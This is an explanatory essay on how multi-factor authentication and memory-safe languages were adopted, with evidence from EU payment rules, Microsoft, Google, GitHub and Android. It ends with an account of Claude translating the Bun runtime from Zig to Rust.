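### Europe's rule for payments

A 2015 European Union law, usually called PSD2, required banks and other payment firms to use "strong customer authentication", which is MFA with an extra requirement for online payments. The bank must also create a code that works only for that payment, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 purchase can't use it to send himself €4,000.

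The duty took effect in September 2019, but many banks and shops weren't ready, and regulators gave them until the end of 2020 to apply it to online card payments, so 2021 was its first full year. The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that fraud fell from 0.036% of the value of card payments in 2020 to 0.028% in 2021, the lowest share since the series began in 2008. Fraud committed without the physical card, most of it online, fell by 12% even though total card spending rose by 12%.

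The bank pointed out that the pandemic also changed how people shopped and travelled in those two years. Payments to countries outside the European payments area give a rough check, because the pandemic affected them too but the rule mostly didn't. Payments from European cards to other countries inside the area rose by 25.5% and fraud on them fell by 16%, so the fraud rate fell by about a third. Outside the area, payments rose by 21.6% and fraud rose by 6%, so the rate fell by about 13%. If the rate inside would otherwise have fallen by 13% as well, the rule cut it by about a further quarter. The figures include payments in shops, so the effect on online payments was probably larger. But some criminals may have moved to payments outside the area, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

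In *The security of retail payment instruments*, a Bank of Italy paper, Cologgi (2023) used reports from more than 500 Italian payment firms. Most online card payments in Italy had no strong authentication until the end of 2020. The share that did rose to almost half in 2021, and the fraud rate on remote card payments fell by 52% between 2019 and 2021. By comparing changes within each firm, Cologgi estimated that strong authentication made a domestic card payment 58% less risky.

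The 58% is less reliable than the fall in the fraud rate. Cologgi measured how much a firm's total fraud rose when it handled 1% more payments of each kind, and got 0.13% for payments with strong authentication and 0.31% for payments without. If a bank handles €30 million of payments with strong authentication and €70 million without, and thieves steal 0.1% of each, its fraud totals €100,000. Another 1% of payments with strong authentication adds €300, or 0.3%, while another 1% of the rest adds €700, or 0.7%. By this measure, payments with strong authentication are 57% less risky, although the risk per euro is the same. They were the minority in Italy for the whole period, so some of the 58% may reflect their smaller volume.

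Comparisons within a single year have a different weakness. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) gives central bank figures for the first half of 2025, when fraud made up 0.011% of the value of card payments with strong authentication and 0.037% of the value of those without it. But paying in a shop with a card and PIN also uses two factors, and 96% of card fraud by value happened online, so the figures partly compare shop payments with online ones.

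The clearest contrast is between payments inside and outside the European Economic Area, because the law does not require strong authentication outside it. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), card fraud in 2024 was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area. Italian figures in Il Sole 24 Ore are similar. Only 2% of card payments went outside the area, but they accounted for a quarter of card fraud, about 16 times the rate inside. Some of this difference is the rule preventing fraud, and some is criminals targeting payments that the rule doesn't cover.

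Total fraud did not keep falling. In the European Economic Area it rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at about 0.002% of all payments. In France, the Banque de France's *Annual Report of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means 2024* (2025) puts it at just under €1.2 billion a year since 2022. Criminals increasingly trick account holders into approving the payment themselves, and a second factor doesn't prevent this because the customer uses it willingly. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, so Europe's banks had less reason to prevent this fraud than to prevent fraud they had to refund.

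The rule also lets firms skip the check for small sums, regular payments, trusted recipients, and payments that their own analysis rates as low-risk. According to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, the large number of fraudulent card payments suggests that criminals may be exploiting these exemptions. The exemptions exist because the check reduces sales. One Italian bank calculated that problems with the check caused 22% of online purchases to fail in the first half of 2021. Shops lost those sales, while much of the check's benefit went to banks and cardholders.

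### Switching it on for people

Microsoft's experience with its business customers comes close to testing the effect of the default alone. When Microsoft first offered MFA to all of them, fewer than 2% of monthly users had it, according to Miller (2025), an analyst who follows the company. Weinert (2020) wrote in *Introducing security defaults* that even after "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops", only about 9% of these users had ever encountered MFA, by the most optimistic measure. The month Weinert's post appeared, criminals compromised 1.2 million business accounts, or 0.5% of the total, according to Sophos' *99% of compromised Microsoft enterprise accounts lack MFA*.

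In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on "security defaults" for newly created organisations. All staff had to register for MFA, and Microsoft asked for the second factor mainly when they used a new device or program. It also blocked older email programs that couldn't handle MFA. An administrator could switch the defaults off. By January 2020 they covered more than 60,000 new organisations, and only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to write more detailed rules.

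Microsoft already sold the technology and customers could still refuse it, so the near-universal uptake came from changing the default settings. New organisations are the easiest case, though, since they have no old equipment to replace and no staff used to logging in another way. Microsoft also included the defaults in every plan, so customers no longer had to pay extra for this basic protection.

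Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that the defaults protected 30 million organisations, which had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall. MFA can't explain the whole difference, because Microsoft had linked blocking the old email programs to a 67% lower risk, and small new firms may attract fewer attackers. In December 2021, Microsoft counted only 22% of its business customers as using strong authentication. It then extended the defaults to older organisations that had never changed their security settings, and expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. It began with organisations that no longer used the old programs, leaving the hardest cases for last.

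In 2018, under 10% of active Google accounts used MFA. In 2021 Google began enrolling people automatically, starting with accounts that already had a working phone or other backup. It planned to add 150 million accounts by the end of the year and to make YouTube creators turn MFA on by 1 November or lose access to their channels (Fortune, 2021). Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, announced that Google had enrolled the 150 million accounts, had required MFA of over 2 million creators, and had seen 50% fewer compromised accounts among these users.

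The 50% drop is hard to interpret. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* pointed out that Google did not disclose how many accounts were compromised. Kim's wording suggests that Google compared the same users before and after enrollment, but according to 9to5Google it compared them with people who were not enrolled. If so, part of the difference may come from which accounts Google chose to enroll, since people who keep their recovery details up to date may also be more careful with passwords.

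Halving is also a much smaller reduction than the 98.6% that Meyer and colleagues found for leaked passwords at Microsoft, probably in part because Google's automatic checks were already stopping most attacks. Some attackers avoid the login altogether by using malicious software to copy a cookie, the small file that a website leaves on a user's computer after she logs in so that she needn't log in again on every page. With the cookie, the attacker can get in without a password or a code.

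The 150 million people Google enrolled automatically were probably no more than a tenth of its users, since Gmail alone had 1.5 billion in 2018. Even so, automatic enrolment brought MFA to about 75 times as many people as the YouTube rule did, and it took Google less than a year.

### What insurers asked for

In May 2021 criminals used the password to a disused remote-access account without MFA to break into Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for days and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Insurers, which had been paying many such claims, raised prices steeply, and many began refusing to cover firms without MFA on remote access, email and administrator accounts.

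An insurer has a good reason to insist on MFA because it pays for part of the loss, but it usually learns about a firm's defences from a form the firm fills in. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used MFA to protect its servers. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers found that the firm used MFA only on its firewall. Travelers sued, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. After an attack on the Canadian city of Hamilton in February 2024, the city's insurer rejected a claim for about C$5 million because the city had not fully introduced MFA. The city had by then spent about C$18 million on its response.

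Some evidence suggests that insurers' conditions changed what firms bought. In a 2024 survey of 5,000 IT managers, commissioned by a company that sells security software, 97% of those with insurance said they had improved their defences to help with their cover. The survey didn't separate MFA from other defences, and managers may credit insurers for purchases they would have made anyway after reading about the Colonial Pipeline attack.

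There is less evidence that the conditions made firms safer. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers on its application forms with their later claims. Firms that reported MFA on all remote access, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data were only about 29% less likely to suffer a successful attack. Partial MFA made no clear difference. Some firms may have overstated their use of MFA, as International Control Services did. MFA on a login page also doesn't stop attackers who get in through an unpatched flaw.

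### GitHub's rule for developers

GitHub is the main website where programmers store and share code. Someone who takes over a popular developer's account can add malicious code to a program that thousands of companies then install. This is a strong example of Varian's externality, because the developer bears little of the resulting loss. GitHub is the intermediary between the developer and the people at risk.

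GitHub announced in *Software security starts with the developer* (May 2022) that everyone who contributed code would need MFA by the end of 2023, when about 16.5% of its active users had it. *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) limited the first phase to the accounts that could do the most harm, such as those of people who publish packages, run organisations or contribute to the roughly four million most important projects. GitHub split these people into groups and checked how many were locked out and how many asked for help before moving on to the next group.

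GitHub notified the first group on 13 March 2023. Users had 45 days to enrol and could then delay for another week, after which those who hadn't enrolled lost access to most of the site. They could use an authenticator app, text messages, a security key or GitHub's own phone app. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023), users who were permanently locked out could detach their email address from the old account and use it for a new one.

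GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. It doesn't say what happened to the other 5%, some of whom may have stopped contributing. The 54% rise in MFA use among all active contributors is much less impressive because that group includes people the rule did not cover. If these contributors had started at 16.5%, the rate among active users in general, the rise would have brought them to about 25%.

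When GitHub made MFA compulsory, requests for help with it fell by a third, despite the common fear that locked-out users would flood the help desk. Requests to recover an account that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%. These figures leave out anyone who was locked out and gave up without asking for help. GitHub encouraged people to register a spare second factor and asked each user to confirm that theirs still worked 28 days after setting it up. A quarter of users fixed a mistake or replaced a lost device at that point. A second factor can also make accounts easier to recover, because it gives people another way to prove who they are. As Microsoft pressed its consumer users to add one, the share who got back in without help after forgetting a password rose from under 20% in 2014 to over 90% in 2019.

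### The breaches of 2024 and the rules around them

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read its senior staff's email after guessing the password of an old test account that had no MFA. Four years before the break-in, Microsoft had told its customers that MFA could stop more than 99.9% of such attacks. In February 2024 hackers broke into Change Healthcare, also through an account without MFA, and exposed the records of about 190 million people, most of whom had never dealt with the company directly.

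From April 2024, criminals stole data that large companies kept with Snowflake, a cloud database service. They logged in to accounts that had no MFA, using passwords that malicious software had collected from the computers of customers' staff and contractors, in some cases as early as 2020. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found no break-in at Snowflake itself. Snowflake and Mandiant warned roughly 165 organisations. The stolen data included call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, as well as Ticketmaster customer data.

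Snowflake offered MFA, but each user had to turn it on, and administrators had no simple way to require it for everyone. The contract made customers responsible for their own logins, and they and their customers suffered most of the damage. In July 2024 Snowflake let administrators make MFA compulsory. In October it turned MFA on by default for people in new accounts, and in December it announced a plan to block password-only logins by November 2025. The technology hadn't changed in those months, but Snowflake's reputation was now at risk.

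In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring MFA, with no permanent opt-out, for anyone who logged in to the control pages of Azure, its cloud computing service. By March 2025 it was enforcing this for every Azure customer. In October 2025 it extended the rule to command-line tools, which many firms use in automated scripts. The delay gave customers time to find scripts that logged in with a person's account, since an unattended script can't answer a phone prompt.

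Legislation has been slower. In December 2024 the US health department proposed making MFA compulsory, with few exceptions, for health-care organisations, whose existing security rule does not mention it. New York's financial regulator started before the breaches, with a 2017 rule that required MFA for access to a firm's network from outside (Steptoe, *Final NYDFS Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect*) and otherwise let firms decide based on their own risk assessments. Since 1 November 2025 it has required MFA for anyone using any of a firm's systems, including suppliers and contractors, although some small firms are partly exempt (Greenberg Traurig, *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules*, 2025).

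The New York regulator can fine firms, and Steptoe mentions a $2 million penalty in 2025. Firms must certify every year that they comply, and the first certificates to cover the wider MFA requirement were due by 15 April 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's new MFA guidance* (2026). Because a firm certifies what it believes about itself, it can be wrong in good faith, as UnitedHealth might have been if it had signed one, since its policy required MFA everywhere.

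### From codes to passkeys

While these rules were spreading, criminals got better at stealing the second factor. In the summer of 2022, one group texted links to fake login pages to employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Twilio employees entered their passwords, and the criminals reached the data of more than a hundred customers. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords, but the company had given all its staff security keys, so the criminals could not use the passwords to log in.

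GitHub had the same trouble with npm, its library of shared JavaScript code, where publishers of popular packages already had to use MFA. In September 2025 one of them received an email, apparently from npm, telling him to update his MFA settings, and he typed his password and code into a fake page. The attackers used them at once to log in to an account that any figure for MFA adoption would count as protected. They added code for stealing cryptocurrency to 18 packages that programmers downloaded more than two billion times a week. Later that month GitHub said it would phase out app codes for npm in favour of phishing-resistant methods.

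Passkeys are the main phishing-resistant method for the general public. When a customer creates a passkey for her bank, her phone makes two linked keys, keeps the private one and sends the bank the public one. To log her in, the bank sends a random number. She unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the number with the private key. The bank can check the signature with the public key but can't produce one. The phone also ties each passkey to the address of the site it was made for, so a fake page at another address gets no signature, and she has no code to give away.

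Security keys worked on the same principle, but people had to buy them, and websites had little reason to support a device that few people owned. Apple, Google and Microsoft avoided this first-adopter problem from 2022 by building passkeys into their phones and computers. Their systems copy passkeys to a user's other devices, so someone who loses a phone can still log in.

Passkeys have spread faster than earlier methods. GitHub users registered nearly 1.4 million in about nine months from July 2023, and by the end of 2024 Google had reported that more than 800 million of its accounts had used one. But most sites keep the password and text-message code as a fallback. Attackers can use a fake page to tell a customer that her passkey isn't working and ask for the code, so the account is only as safe as the weakest method it accepts. Attackers can also get past a passkey by using a stolen session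 cookie.

### How many use it, and what made the difference

Estimates of MFA adoption cover different groups. The identity company Okta found that 70% of its customers' employees used MFA in January 2025, and 14% used a phishing-resistant kind. Those customers had bought a product for managing logins, so they were probably ahead of other firms. In the British government's 2025 survey, 40% of businesses had MFA on their networks or applications, and most British businesses are very small.

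Large firms use MFA much more than small ones. In 2019 the password company LastPass put MFA use at 87% in firms with more than 10,000 staff and 27% in firms with 25 or fewer. In a 2022 survey by the Cyber Readiness Institute, an American non-profit, 46% of small-business owners said they had introduced MFA, but only 13% required it for most logins. Many small firms have no IT staff to read the advice, so a default should help them most.

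| Lever | Group it covered | MFA use before | MFA use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's payment rule | Online card payments in Italy | A minority until the end of 2020 | Almost half in 2021 |
| Microsoft's default | New business customers | About 9% of all business users | All but a few hundred of 60,000 organisations |
| Google's automatic enrolment | Accounts with a working backup | None of those it enrolled | 150 million accounts within a year |
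| GitHub's requirement | Its most influential contributors | About 16.5% of all active users | Nearly 95% of those covered |

The table omits insurers' conditions and New York's rule because their effect on uptake is much harder to count. Of the four entries, the defaults and GitHub's requirement raised uptake most within the groups they covered. Google was the fastest, at about nine months from its first announcement, while GitHub took almost two years. The European law took six years from adoption to its first full year in force, but it reached banks and shops that no single company could have compelled.

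The "before" figures mostly describe a wider population than the "after" figures, which exaggerates the gains. Google and Microsoft also started with the accounts that were easiest to move. Other changes in the same period make the causes harder to separate. The pandemic sent office staff home in 2020, giving employers a new reason to protect remote logins, and ransomware frightened managers and insurers at about the same time. Phones with fingerprint readers became common, so part of the improvement is technical. A small firm that got MFA through Microsoft's default in 2021 could truthfully report it on its insurance form in 2022, and both Microsoft and the insurer could claim the credit. The strongest evidence for incentives and defaults is therefore the sudden change among Microsoft's new customers and GitHub's contributors, who already had access to the technology but mostly had not used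 it.

Online shops lost some sales because of Europe's rule, while Microsoft, Google and GitHub paid for the design work and support, and their users spent a little extra time. GitHub spent about a year on research and design before it required anything. It could spread that effort over millions of accounts, which a small website could not do. GitHub could also require multi-factor authentication with little fear of losing users, because developers' projects and colleagues were already on the site, and moving them elsewhere would have been far more trouble than installing an app.

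## Memory-safe languages: from Hoare's warning of 1980 to Rust in 2026

Memory safety has had the longest adoption gap of the three defences. It depends mostly on the language the programmers used, so it is harder to add afterwards than MFA, which Microsoft could turn on for its customers without rewriting any of their software. The computer scientist Tony Hoare was already complaining about the delay in 1980, when he received the Turing Award.

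In the early 1960s Hoare worked on a version of the ALGOL 60 programming language at Elliott Brothers, a small computer manufacturer. Whenever a customer's program used an item from a list, the system first checked that the list had such an item. The checks took computing time and memory, which were both scarce then. In *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off for programs in regular use. All of them said no, because they knew how often such errors happened and how disastrous an undetected one could be. He said that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such a basic precaution "would have long been against the law".

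This is one man's recollection of one company, and his customers were in an unusual position. They had bought a tool for writing their own programs, so they could weigh how much the checks slowed those programs against the harm they would have suffered from errors. A company that sells software to others loses sales if its program is slow, but the buyers lose most of the money if someone breaks in.

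*Secure by Design* (Google, 2024) dates the first report of a memory flaw to 1972. The first famous attack came on 2 November 1988, when a program now known as the Morris worm spread to thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains how it got in. Many computers ran a service called finger, which told anyone who asked whether a particular person was logged in. Finger read each request with gets, a standard C routine that copies an incoming line into a fixed-size space without checking whether the line fits. The worm sent a line that was too long, and the excess took control of the program, as the 300-character name does in the clinic example.

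A memory-safe language would have closed only one of the worm's four ways in. The other three were a testing option that administrators had left on in a mail program, easily guessed passwords, and settings that let users move between machines without a password. Spafford noted that experienced C programmers knew the routine gets was dangerous and that many used it anyway. He expected this to continue and new flaws to appear as people forgot the attack. The C standard kept gets until 2011.

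### Why programmers stayed with C and C++

A program can misuse memory in two main ways. It can go past the end of a list, as gets did, or it can keep using a piece of memory after giving it back, when the computer may have put something else there. Catching the first error takes one comparison each time the program uses a list. Preventing the second usually took a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and finds memory the program no longer needs. The collector slows the program and can cause the unpredictable pauses that CISA warned about.

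Garbage collection would hardly affect the clinic's booking program, which spends most of its time waiting for the receptionist to type, but it might seriously affect an operating system, a browser or the software in a car's brakes. Languages with garbage collectors therefore took over a large part of programming, but not all of it. According to *The Great Despiser*, a DFRLab article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the four most popular languages are Java, Python, JavaScript and C#. All four appeared between 1991 and 2000, and all are memory-safe. Programmers probably chose them mainly to avoid managing memory by hand, and got the safety as a by-product.

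The adoption gap was in the underlying software. According to *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, the systems that run Java, JavaScript and Python programs often contain a lot of C and C++, so an attacker may be able to get past a safe language by attacking the system that runs it. Companies that made this software had reasons besides speed to stay with C and C++. New C++ code fits easily into an old C++ program, and the staff already know the language. Converting working code also takes engineers away from features customers have asked for, which mattered a great deal in the race to market. The paper, by twenty-one specialists, describes this opportunity cost as more important than the direct cost of the change.

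The losses from memory errors fell mostly on the people who ran the software. Code Red, Slapper, Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry all exploited such errors.

### Cheaper protection for unsafe code

The makers of operating systems and compilers found ways to make memory errors harder to exploit without removing the errors. Three of these methods became standard, and each would have interfered with the attack on the clinic, in which a long name overwrites the address of the next instruction.

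| Defence | How it interferes with the attack | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | The compiler puts a secret number between the name and the address, and the program stops if the number has changed | Learn the number first, or overwrite something that it does not guard |
| Non-executable memory | The processor will not run instructions from memory that holds data, so the attacker cannot send her own instructions inside the name | Make the program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order |
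| Address randomisation | The operating system puts parts of the program in random places, so the attacker does not know which address to write | Guess the address, or learn it through another flaw |

These defences spread much faster than safe languages because hardly anyone had to do anything. A company gets canaries by rebuilding its program with a newer compiler, and the operating system and processor supply the other two. Programmers don't have to change how they write code, and old code benefits too. Microsoft brought non-executable memory to Windows in the same 2004 Windows XP update that pushed users towards automatic patches. One supplier's decision could protect millions of people, and each machine gained the same protection however many others had it, so there was no first-adopter problem.

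But the protection is partial. Suppose a program can start at any of 256 addresses, and the computer picks one when it boots. An attacker who guesses wrong crashes the program, but if it restarts automatically at the same address, she will need only about 128 tries on average. None of the three defences stops a program from reading too much memory, so some attacks work without overwriting anything. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let anyone retrieve up to 64 kilobytes of whatever a server had stored in memory next to a short message, sometimes including passwords.

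The overhead of these defences also grows as they accumulate, because each one makes a program slightly slower or larger for as long as people use it. Google (2024) noted that this recurring burden often puts security in conflict with a product's other needs. Companies also searched for flaws by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. This works only if teams keep finding time to run the tests and fix the flaws. Hamed Okhravi, a security researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes one newer group of partial defences, which keep moving a program's code around in memory, as "quick wins" that protect old systems during a move to safer languages (MIT, *Memory safety is at a tipping point*, 2025).

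After years of this work, Microsoft reported in July 2019 that memory errors still made up about 70% of the flaws it dealt with each year. According to DFRLab, they had made up more than two-thirds of Microsoft's flaws since 2006. In 2020 Google's Chrome engineers also gave a figure of about 70% for the browser's serious flaws, and about half of those memory errors involved memory that the program had already released.

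The twenty-one specialists report that the rate of memory flaws stayed roughly constant for more than two decades. That is better evidence that the partial defences failed than the steady 70% share, which would also have held if flaws of every kind had halved. The 70% figure applies to large products written mostly in C and C++. A web shop written in Java would have few memory errors of its own but plenty of other flaws.

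### How Rust made safety cheap at run time

Rust, a Mozilla-sponsored language that reached its first stable version in 2015, prevents both kinds of memory error without a garbage collector. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the program frees the memory when the owner has finished with it. The owner can hand the data over for good or lend it, either to several readers or to a single borrower that may change it, but not to both at once. No loan can outlast the owner. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs and rejects any program that breaks them.

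Here is a mistake that the clinic's programmer might make:

```
let name = String::from("Ada Jones");
send_reminder(name);
println!("{}", name);
```

The first line stores a patient's name. The second passes it to the reminder code, which frees the memory when it finishes. The third tries to print the name. A C compiler would normally accept the equivalent C code, and the program might print whatever had since been stored there, such as another patient's phone number. Rust's compiler rejects the third line. The programmer can fix the mistake by lending the name instead, which takes an extra "&" in the second line and a matching change in the reminder code.

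The compiler does this work once, when the programmer builds the software, so it doesn't slow the program down on the user's computer. Rust still checks positions in a list while the program runs, but the compiler can often leave out unnecessary checks, and the rest usually slow the program only slightly. Programmers, however, have to learn to write code that the compiler will accept. DFRLab describes this as painful, especially at first, and notes that Rust still has relatively few experts.

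Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the Rust compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" so that reviewers know where to look most carefully. So from 2015, operating system makers could no longer argue that memory safety had to make their systems slow, but they could still reasonably say that they had no programmers who knew Rust.

### Android's record, 2019 to 2025

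Memory errors had been the largest cause of security flaws in Android, Google's phone operating system, since its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. Around 2019 Google began moving new development to memory-safe languages, first mainly Java and Kotlin and later Rust as well. It left most of the old C and C++ code unchanged except for bug fixes. The figures below come from Google's posts and cover flaws of high or critical severity. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

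| Year | Memory flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | 115 |
| 2025 | Not given | Under 20% | Not known |

The falling share of memory flaws exaggerates the improvement, because the number of other flaws seems to have roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. The number of memory flaws is the better measure, and it fell by 84% in five years. Google (2022) also found that other kinds of flaws were less dangerous. Memory errors were only 36% of the flaws in 2022, but 86% of the most severe flaws and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely.

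This may seem puzzling, since most of Android's code was still written in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so most of the remaining flaws are in new or recently changed code. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The higher figure comes from Android and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It corresponds to an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, which means that about half of the flaws disappear every 1.7 years.

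Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden memory flaws with an average lifetime of 2.5 years. People find and fix about 400 a year, so if programmers add another 400 a year in new code, the total stays the same. If the programmers then start writing almost all new code in Rust and add only 40 flaws a year, about 220 flaws remain after five years, and people find about 90 a year, even though nobody has rewritten any old code. A team that began by converting its oldest code would have spent its time on the code with the fewest flaws left.

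Android's memory flaws fell at about the speed this predicts. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports "less than 50" for 2024. A fall from 223 in 2019 to 50 in 2024 means the number halved about every 2.3 years, while Google's projection of 36 for 2024 means halving every 1.9 years. Both are a little slower than the predicted 1.7 years, which is expected because programmers were still adding some C++.

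Google warned that the correlation did not prove the languages caused the fall in memory flaws, because over the same years it had also improved its defences for C and C++ and done more fuzzing. But other projects that used the same tools saw no comparable change, and the share of memory flaws closely followed the share of new code in unsafe languages. The decline also depends on people finding the old flaws and phone owners installing the patches. Flaws last 2.5 years on average, but some may survive much longer.

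### When the safer language was also quicker to work in

Google adopted Rust for security, and the fall in memory flaws mostly benefits phone owners. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported that Google's own programmers also benefited, which he called the "biggest surprise". He compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of Google engineers.

- Teams withdrew medium and large Rust changes about four times less often than C++ ones.
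- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions before approval.
- They spent about 25% less time in review.

When a team withdraws a change, its engineers have to stop other work, find the fault and go through review again. How much time Google saves with Rust depends on how often this happens, which Vander Stoep's summary doesn't include. If a team making 1,000 changes would withdraw 4% of them in C++ but 1% in Rust, and each withdrawal takes three working days, Rust saves 90 working days. If the rates are 0.4% and 0.1%, it saves nine.

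The comparison may also overstate Rust's advantage. Teams often use Rust for new components, while a C++ change is more likely to touch old code that few people fully understand. Comparing changes of similar size doesn't remove that difference.

Even so, savings like these change the economics, because they go to the company that decides which language to use. Varian's computer owner would not spend money to protect strangers, but a company that switches languages to save time will protect them anyway. But the savings came too late to persuade anyone at the start. In 2019 Google could see the cost of training and new tools, but it could not reliably compare the two languages until its engineers were writing as much Rust as C++, in about 2024. A smaller company would have had less reason to wait that long.

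Vander Stoep also estimated that Android's Rust code had 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's older C and C++, a more than thousandfold reduction. The Rust figure comes from one known flaw in roughly five million lines, which Google fixed before release. An estimate based on one flaw is shaky, and some flaws in new code won't have been found yet, but even with another 49 the rate would still be 100 times lower than for C and C++. The known flaw was in an unsafe block, and such blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust. One of the partial defences, a memory system that leaves guarded gaps between large pieces of data, would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, so Google has kept those defences too.

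### Government advice and industry's objections

American officials began to press for a change while Android's figures were falling. In November 2022 the National Security Agency advised organisations to move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible. CISA asked software makers to publish plans for doing so in a guide of December 2023, and the White House made a similar appeal in February 2024. CISA and the FBI later urged makers of existing products written in unsafe languages to publish their plans by 1 January 2026. These documents were advice, unlike CISA's patching orders to federal agencies, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

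The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, set out industry's doubts in September 2023. It called for better tools, more training and incentives for writing new code in memory-safe languages, and it warned against pushing companies to convert old code. DFRLab agreed with most of these recommendations but thought the arguments for them were poor.

The BSA asked, for example, why governments did not simply require everyone to convert their code. DFRLab replied that nobody had proposed this. The BSA also said that many developers had no experience with memory-safe languages, which is true of Rust but not of Java or Python. DFRLab disputed the claim that many companies had already dealt with the risk by scanning their code. It said that Apple, Google and Microsoft still found, after years of scanning, that most of their flaws were memory errors,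 so smaller companies were unlikely to solve the problem this way.

Two of the BSA's objections are harder to dismiss. The first was that new code brings new mistakes. DFRLab reasonably asked the BSA to name any kind of flaw that safe languages create on a scale comparable to two-thirds of all flaws, but a rewrite could still go badly. The second was that a company might get more security for its money from something else, such as MFA. DFRLab agreed that this could be true but complained that the BSA had offered no figures. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison, and Gordon and Loeb's model implies that the answer would differ between companies.

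The two sides also disagreed about where to start. The BSA thought that writing new programs in memory-safe languages would improve security more than converting old ones for the same investment, while DFRLab argued that some old programs are important enough to be worth converting. Android's experience mostly supports the BSA, because writing new code safely was enough to reduce the number of flaws quickly. It is less relevant to a program that has nearly stopped changing but still runs somewhere important, such as the control system of a power station. Such a program has fewer flaws left, but a company can't dilute them with new code, and patches may take years to reach the equipment.

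### Translating old code with AI

Companies rarely convert old programs by hand because it takes so long. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a project planned for nine months typically takes 18 or more. Other programmers keep adding features to the old version, and the people doing the rewrite have to add them to the new one too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called TRACTOR that aims to translate C into Rust automatically with AI. The Defense Department, which has billions of lines of C and C++, is an obvious first customer for it.

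Anthropic, the private company that makes the Claude AI models, bought Bun in December 2025 and translated it into Rust in May 2026. Bun is a free program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days.

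Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then about 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One copy translated each file, and two others, which saw the translation but not the reasoning behind it, looked for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. The copies spent the remaining days fixing the compiler's errors and then the failures in Bun's own tests, which made over a million checks. Those tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Rust version.

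At Anthropic's public prices the work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. He said they would never have done it, and would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the defence became cheap enough to be worth buying. At the same rate, a billion lines would cost about $310 million, but that is probably too low for most old software, which rarely has a million tests to show whether a translation works.

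Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, fixed 128 bugs from the previous version, many of them memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished using. The translation also introduced 19 known faults. In one, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the finished program, along with a step the program needed. Sumner's team had built the Zig version for macOS and Linux with the list checks off, an option that Hoare's customers had refused in the 1960s. The Rust version keeps them on, so when the port exposed an old mistake that went one place past the end of a list, the program crashed instead of overwriting its own memory.

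Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that nobody had reviewed a million lines of new code. He asked why Bun's tests would catch the bugs in the Rust version when they had missed so many in the Zig one. He thought the Zig version had been unreliable because the team rushed, and that they could have made some of the later improvements, such as smaller files, without changing language. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, and Sumner works for the company that sells Claude, so neither is a neutral judge. But Kelley admitted that he had not expected the translation to work.

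His point about the tests holds for ordinary mistakes, since tests catch only what someone thought to test. It applies less to memory errors, because the compiler rules them out in most of the new code whether or not a test exists. They can still get through in unsafe blocks and at the boundaries with C libraries. Claude's reviewing copies caught one such error, where the program freed memory that a C library was still using and the compiler had accepted it.

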